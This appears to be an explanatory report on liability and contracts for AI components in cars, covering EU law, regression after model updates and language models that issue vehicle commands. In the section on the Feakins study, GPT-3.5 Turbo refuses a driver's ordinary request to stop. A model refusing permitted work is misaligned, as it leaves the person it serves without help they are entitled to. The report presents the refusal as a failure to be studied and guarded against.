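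- **A deposit.** A third party stores the data, the model and the records, and releases them after a serious accident or if the supplier goes bankrupt. Someone has to check at the time of deposit that the files are complete.

A deposit also protects an honest supplier. If the third party records a digital fingerprint of every file at release, the supplier can prove that it did not rewrite its test report after an accident.

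### Who is liable under the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets common rules for compensating people harmed by defective products. It applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The directive explicitly counts software as a product, and its introduction treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. A company that supplies only a trained model can therefore be liable too.

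A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Type approval, a certificate or compliance with a purchase specification does not by itself determine whether a product is defective. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions and safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with automatic braking, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it.

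The car's manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective car, including damage from a defective component that it installed or allowed someone else to install. The component's maker is also liable if a defect in its component made the car defective. An injured person can then claim the full amount from either one, and no contract between the companies can limit that right.

Under Article 11, a component maker is not liable if it proves that the car's defect is attributable to the car's design or to the car manufacturer's instructions. Either company can also escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence depends on what was objectively knowable, so a company cannot rely on it merely because it never looked for the defect.

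The directive also affects the conflict over trade secrets. Once an injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it must have the power to protect trade secrets when it does. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product is defective. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The defendant can rebut both presumptions, but a manufacturer that never obtained the supplier's test records may have little evidence to do so. The purchase contract should therefore give the manufacturer the right to obtain those records after an accident.

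A manufacturer that has paid compensation can seek a contribution from the supplier under national law. If the supplier of the defective software was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market, the two companies can exclude this right by contract. The injured person can still claim against the supplier.

### Whether the AI Act requires an agreement

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to make a written agreement with any company that supplies a component, tool or service for that system. The agreement must specify the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this is meant to let the provider fully comply with its own duties, and that model suppliers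 are included. Recital 88 in the Act's introduction, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also mentions training, retraining and testing, so a company that only tests models could be covered.

This duty does not generally apply to the braking system of a type-approved car. Annex I of the Act, as adopted in 2024, divides regulated products into two lists. Under *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, a manufacturer that sells a high-risk safety component under its own name becomes the provider if the product is in Section A. Vehicle type approval is in Section B, to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 25 is not one of them. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

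The exception covers AI that is high-risk because it is part of the regulated product. A system that a haulage company uses to rate its drivers' performance could instead be high-risk because it is used in employment, and the full duties could then apply even though its camera is in a truck.

Lawmakers reopened the Act in 2026. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement among parliamentary officials to extend the cooperation duties and penalise breaches, so companies should check the current text. For an ordinary car, a manufacturer can still use the four items in Article 25(4) as headings for its contract, but it has to negotiate them because the Act does not require the supplier to provide them.

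### A detector that met its specification

Suppose a manufacturer orders a detector that must detect more than 91% of pedestrians on city streets by day. The supplier's detector detects 97% of them and passes the agreed test, which includes 470 pedestrians. But it detects only 85% of wheelchair users, who make up one pedestrian in 200, so the test probably included only two or three of them. A year later, one of the cars hits a wheelchair user whom the detector missed throughout the car's approach. The driver did not react, and the camera and brakes worked as specified.

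The supplier's process claim may well be true, and its performance claim certainly is. One collision does not disprove the manufacturer's risk claim either, since an acceptable risk is not zero. But investigators will find that nobody had set a limit for wheelchair users, so the assurance case had no evidence that the risk to them was acceptable.

The injured person never agreed to the 91% and can sue both companies. The court would ask whether the car was as safe as people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer could point to instructions that tell the driver to stay attentive, and the injured person could answer that the function exists to help when the driver does not react. If the court finds the car defective, the manufacturer is liable. The supplier's position would depend largely on the project records. No court has yet applied the directive, so these effects are likely but not certain.

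| What the records show | Likely effect for the supplier |
|---|---|
| It reported the 85%, and the manufacturer launched the car unchanged | It can argue that the defect comes from the car's design or the manufacturer's instructions |
| It knew about the 85% and kept it to itself | That defence is much weaker, and the manufacturer may also have a claim under the contract |
| Neither company tested wheelchair users separately | Each can blame the other, and both may be liable |

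In the last case, the companies could hardly argue that the problem was impossible to discover, because a test with a few hundred wheelchair users would have revealed it. If the damages are €2 million, the injured person can collect the full amount from the manufacturer, which must then recover any share from the supplier. In that dispute, a dated message reporting the 85%, with the manufacturer's reply, would probably help the supplier more than its certificate or the test it passed.

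## Model updates and general-purpose models

If a supplier reports that a detector finds 85% of wheelchair users, that figure applies only to the version tested. The supplier might later retrain the detector on more pictures of wheelchair users and send the manufacturer a new file with the same input and output formats. Training adjusts all the weights together, so the new version may also respond differently to any other pedestrian. It is a new component, and the old test results no longer apply to it.

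### A better average and more collisions

In this invented example, the companies run both versions on the same 10,000 recorded encounters.

| Situation | Pedestrians | Old version finds | New version finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 8,000 | 7,760 (97.0%) | 7,880 (98.5%) |
| Dusk | 1,500 | 1,410 (94.0%) | 1,425 (95.0%) |
| Rainy night | 500 | 450 (90.0%) | 415 (83.0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,620 (96.2%) | 9,720 (97.2%) |

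In 10,000 encounters, the new version misses 280 people instead of 380, which is 26% fewer, but on rainy nights it misses 85 instead of 50. Suppose drivers fail to brake in time after 2% of misses by day and at dusk, but after 20% on rainy nights. The old version then leads to 16.6 collisions and the new one to 20.9, an increase of 26%.

The totals also don't show how many individual results changed. The new version might find 230 people whom the old one missed, and miss 130 whom the old one found. Those 130 are negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides them by all cases, which gives 1.3%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 1.35%. If the old version had found only half the people,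 the second figure would be twice the first, so a contract has to state which rate it limits.

In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured such losses in two trained planners, which choose a car's path from the positions of surrounding objects. They retrained both planners on seven groups of recorded traffic situations, one group after another, and compared the retrained versions with the originals in simulation. None of the 24 retrained versions measurably beat its original. The 12 versions of one planner together failed 146 scenarios that the original had passed and passed 56 that the original had failed.

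Some of these updates would have passed a test that requires less computation. It measures how far the planned path is from the one a human driver took, without simulating what happens next. By this measure, 6 of the 12 versions were better than the original, although all 12 scored lower than the original in the simulated drives.

One version of the other planner failed 28 of the 48 scenarios that the original had passed, mostly because of the last group of training data. When Li and colleagues mixed stored examples from earlier groups into the training, the resulting version failed only one. This test used 56 scenarios; on a larger set of 630, even that version scored slightly below the original. These were research planners with an artificial sequence of updates, so these results cannot be used to predict how often a commercial camera model will get worse.

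### Clauses for updates

The supplier and the manufacturer can agree on how to handle updates before the first one arrives. The figures in these clauses are examples.

| Subject | Example clause |
|---|---|
| Triggers for re-testing | The supplier reports every change to the weights, training data, labelling guidelines, threshold or image processing. The manufacturer reports every change to the camera, windscreen or operating conditions. Each change starts an impact analysis. |
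| Regression | On the same recorded encounters, recall may not fall by more than one percentage point in any of eight listed situations, at 95% confidence. |
| Version control | Each release number identifies the exact weights, data, guidelines and software. The supplier keeps every released version in working order for 15 years. |
| Field incidents | Each company tells the other within two working days about any collision in which the detector may have missed someone. |
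| Fleet data | The manufacturer provides recordings of agreed events. The supplier trains on one part, and an independent test house keeps the rest for testing. |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists more triggers, including new firmware, a recalibrated sensor, new tasks and newly discovered hazards. It recommends targeted tests for minor changes and re-evaluating the system when a change affects its core behaviour or people's exposure to hazards. According to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), methods such as ReASSURE identify the parts of an assurance case that an update affects. Engineers can use these methods to decide which tests to repeat.

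The regression clause takes the most data to test. Suppose the two versions have equal recall on rainy nights, but 4% of the pedestrians are detected by only one of them. If both versions are tested on the same people, the companies need about 2,500 independent pedestrians for an 80% chance of showing that recall has not fallen by more than one percentage point. At a recall of about 90%, testing each version on different people would take about 11,000 people per version, or nine times as many in total. This is a good reason to keep the old version and the old recordings.

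With eight situations, an updated model that is as good as the old one would pass all eight tests only about one time in six. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 5,100 pedestrians per situation, which is unrealistic for rainy nights. If the companies allow a drop of three points, they need only about 570 per situation. It makes sense to reserve the tightest limits for the few situations in which missing a pedestrian is most likely to lead to an injury.

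Suppliers could not meet a ban on all negative flips. In the planner experiments by Li and colleagues, two training runs that differed only in their random starting values disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. Suppliers can reduce flips by changing how they train, as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) did for two public image collections. The paper notes that flips can also affect images the old model classified with high confidence, so checking only low-confidence images would miss some.

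The clause also needs a fixed point of comparison. If each update may lose one point against the one before it, five updates can lose five points without breaking the limit. The manufacturer should therefore compare every release with both the version it approved at launch and the one now in its cars. Li and colleagues also recommend keeping one group of situations out of the update training and using it only for evaluation. In their tests, one planner's path error on such a group grew from 4.7 to 7.9 metres, while its error on the groups it had trained on grew much less.

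### Who notices that the traffic has changed

A detector can become inadequate even if nobody changes it. Suppose it finds 97% of the pedestrians and riders in a city, but only 70% of people on a new type of seated scooter. When these scooter riders make up a tenth of the people it has to find, its overall recall drops to 94.3%.

The manufacturer is best placed to notice this because it can collect data from its cars. But a detector does not record the people it misses, so the car needs to record other signs of a miss, such as the driver braking hard when the detector has found nothing, or the radar detecting an object where the camera model finds none. Engineers can turn such events into a safety performance indicator, which is a count with an agreed limit. If they expect two events per million kilometres and count six over that distance, the probability of seeing six or more by chance is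 less than 2%. Herd and colleagues point out that runtime monitors typically report only whether the car has broken a limit. To estimate how often failures occur, the manufacturer therefore also needs the distance driven in each condition.

The supplier may still learn of a problem first if it sells the same detector to several manufacturers and one of them reports a collision. To warn the others, it needs permission in each contract to share such reports, at least with the customer's name removed. The supplier is also the most likely to know whether its training images contained seated scooters.

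The manufacturer has to act first, whoever discovers the problem, because only it can restrict the function in cars already on the road. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) states that the safety argument must never be invalid while vehicles are in service, and treats field data as the main source for improving that argument. Retraining and testing can take months, so the manufacturer may have to limit the function to lower speeds or switch it off in the meantime. The supplier must find the cause and deliver a corrected version by an agreed date.

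ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems, also emphasises monitoring after deployment, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). The manufacturer and supplier still need a contract that requires the supplier to help and the manufacturer to share the recordings.

### A model sold to everyone

A manufacturer can use these clauses only if the supplier is willing to sign them. The provider of a large language model may sell the same model to banks, schools and car manufacturers, and may have no interest in agreeing to a recall limit for one customer.

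*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a June 2026 study by Shaun Feakins and colleagues at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines what happens when such a model controls a vehicle. The researchers tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which one program transcribes the driver's speech and a language model chooses a matching vehicle command. They gave each of four models 30 spoken commands, without using a real car.

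When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. In another run, the transcription program returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a change to the left lane. The models' outputs matched those of Talk2Drive's own keyword rules on 57% to 70% of commands. These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the rules wrongly map "Please speed up" to a lane change. Feakins and colleagues present the results as proof that such failures exist, not as an estimate of their frequency.

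The refusal is a problem of value alignment. ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as system behaviour that is "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". It covers the subject in only a few short sections and suggests five methods. The third column includes some difficulties that go beyond the study.

| Method | Who can carry it out | Difficulty for the company building the car |
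|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling, which trains a model further on ratings of its answers | Mainly the model's developer | It is expensive and requires access to the training |
| Value specification | The integrator, by writing instructions for the model | The model may not follow them |
| Adversarial testing | Both | The provider's terms may forbid some tests |
| Robustness testing | Both | It needs a well-defined task, and drivers can phrase a command in countless ways |
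| Ethical framework | The integrator | It helps to judge whether the use is acceptable, but cannot make the car stop |

Only the developer can choose the model's original training data or training method. The integrator can choose between models, test them in the car, write instructions, and add a monitor. It can sometimes fine-tune the model (train it further on the integrator's own examples), but Feakins and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data had unintended effects. OpenAI will also stop letting existing customers start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform from 6 January 2027.

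### Too slow for steering

Even a correct command can arrive too late to be useful. The distances below are how far a car travels at 50 km/h before it receives the command.

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance during each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 25 m and 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 43 m and 63 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 51 m and 73 m |
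| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | over 17 s | 105 s | over 240 m and about 1.5 km |

Newer models may respond faster, but transcribing the speech alone took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average. A safety requirement also has to limit the slowest responses, and 30 commands are too few to estimate those well. At 95% confidence, up to about 10% of responses could take longer than the longest one measured. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason in intermediate steps before answering are unsuitable for this kind of control. This reasoning can improve the answer but makes the delay longer and harder to predict.

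### What current providers promise

A manufacturer that tests a hosted model needs to know that the model will not change after testing. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name for models from the 4.6 generation onward. Some older names point to the most recent dated version, so the model behind them can change.

The provider can still withdraw a model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It will retire Claude Opus 4.5, one of the four models in the June study, on 22 January 2027, 60 days after the announcement. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, and reserves the right to give less for safety or compliance reasons. It announced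 the shutdown of GPT-4.1 only three months ahead.

These periods are short compared with a car's service life. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. At that rate, a car on the road for 15 years would need about ten replacement models, each with its own tests.

The interface can also change while the model stays the same. Some developers set a parameter called temperature to zero to make a model's answers more repeatable. Anthropic removed this parameter from the October 2026 version of its interface, which returns an error if a request contains it.

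OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, and list "product safety components" among those areas. A language model that steers or brakes a car without a person reviewing each action would probably fall under this rule. The policies also forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so a manufacturer should get written permission before it runs the adversarial tests that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests. OpenAI can grant exceptions to individual partners.

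### Four options and a silent change

Suppose the provider replaces the model overnight and tells nobody.

| The integrator's approach | What happens after the change | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Confine the model to functions without a safety requirement | Its answers change, but the car drives as before | It can still give the driver dangerous advice |
| Put a checked component between the model and the vehicle | The checker still blocks forbidden commands | It cannot supply a command the model fails to give |
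| Freeze a version | Nothing, if the model runs on a computer in the car | Old weaknesses remain, and a provider can retire a hosted version |
| Negotiate evidence | The manufacturer may have a claim for breach of contract | The contract does not undo the change in the cars |

Confinement is the safest choice, provided the model has no connection through which it could send a command to the brakes and does not slow down a computer that they depend on. The manufacturer also has to consider what drivers will ask, because a model that explains the owner's manual may be asked whether it is safe to keep driving with a red brake warning light. For such questions, the system can show the approved text from the manual instead of the model's own answer.

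**A checked component** suits commands the driver can do without. The model selects a command from a short list, and conventional software checks the speed and surrounding traffic before carrying it out. The software should also reject a command that arrives too late or follows an empty transcript. These checks would not detect that the model had chosen the left lane instead of the right if both were free, and they could not have helped the driver when the model refused a request to stop. The manufacturer can use simple speech software to recognise "stop" without the language model, and should always provide a working brake pedal.

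**A frozen version** is most reliable when the manufacturer has the weights and runs the model in the car. The provider then cannot change it, but the manufacturer has to produce all the evidence and fix any weakness itself. A hosted version stays frozen only as long as the provider keeps it running. OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down, but a manufacturer would have to negotiate this before selling the first car.

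The model that replaces a frozen version can be better on average and still fail at things the old one did correctly. Sheng and Lu found such losses between successive versions of freely downloadable language models, even though average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in the five main pairs of versions. They also looked for a signal that would predict which answers would go wrong, but no single signal worked best across tasks and updates.

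Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Of the cases they highlight, only one showed a clear gain. There, the method caught 5 of the 17 programming tasks that the update had broken, and the overall gain was about three tasks out of 164. They had chosen the risk signal after seeing the results. The method also needs the old model to be running, so it would not help once that model is retired.

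A manufacturer can negotiate for longer notice of updates, test results and permission to run attacks on the model. It still needs its own way to detect unannounced changes, such as sending the model the same 300 commands every day. If a change affects 1% of commands, the 300 have a 95% chance of including at least one affected command. But a language model can answer the same command differently even when nothing has changed, so the manufacturer first has to learn how much the answers normally vary.

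If a provider accepts no vehicle-specific requirements, only confinement and a good checker still protect the car when the provider changes a hosted model without notice. A frozen version or a better contract makes the function more dependable, but the manufacturer should not need either to keep the car safe.

### Re-testing only what an update affects

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda published in October, builds on the same idea. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as a language model. The agenda proposes that these models supply information and suggestions but never have unconditional control of the vehicle. They would describe the scene as an explicit list of objects and relations, with the uncertainty of each. Other software could check that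 list, and a monitor could hand control to a simpler, verified fallback.

The agenda also proposes writing the connections between components as contracts, so that after an update engineers re-establish only the contracts and evidence the change affects, instead of verifying the whole vehicle again. For example, if a retrained pedestrian detector still never misses the same person more than eight times in a row, the evidence for the tracker and the brakes can remain valid. But if the detector now reports the position of the middle of a person's body instead of their feet, several later calculations may be wrong.

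This would save a lot of work, but the agenda contains no experiment that demonstrates it on a vehicle. Zheng and colleagues write that engineers still need better theories for combining guarantees that hold only with some probability, and rules for deciding when an update or a change in traffic invalidates old evidence. Engineers also need ways to check that the list of objects matches the real scene, because later software can work correctly and still miss a pedestrian who isn't on the list.

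The proposal also does not reduce the testing that the updated component itself needs. Showing that a detector still fulfils a statistical contract takes the thousands of encounters calculated above. If a general-purpose provider has not signed such a contract, the integrator has to write one and test every new version against it.

An update can also invalidate a claim that no single component's contract contains. In the earlier example, a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and, at a correlation of 0.01, both miss the same person about once in 91,000 encounters. If the camera supplier retrains its model using the radar's detections as labels, the model may still miss one in 1,000 and fulfil its contract, but learn to miss some of the people the radar misses. If the correlation rises to 0.1, both miss the same person about once in 9,900 encounters, nine times as often. To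 detect this increase, the manufacturer has to list the assumption of nearly independent misses among the evidence affected by any retraining, and run both models on the same encounters again.
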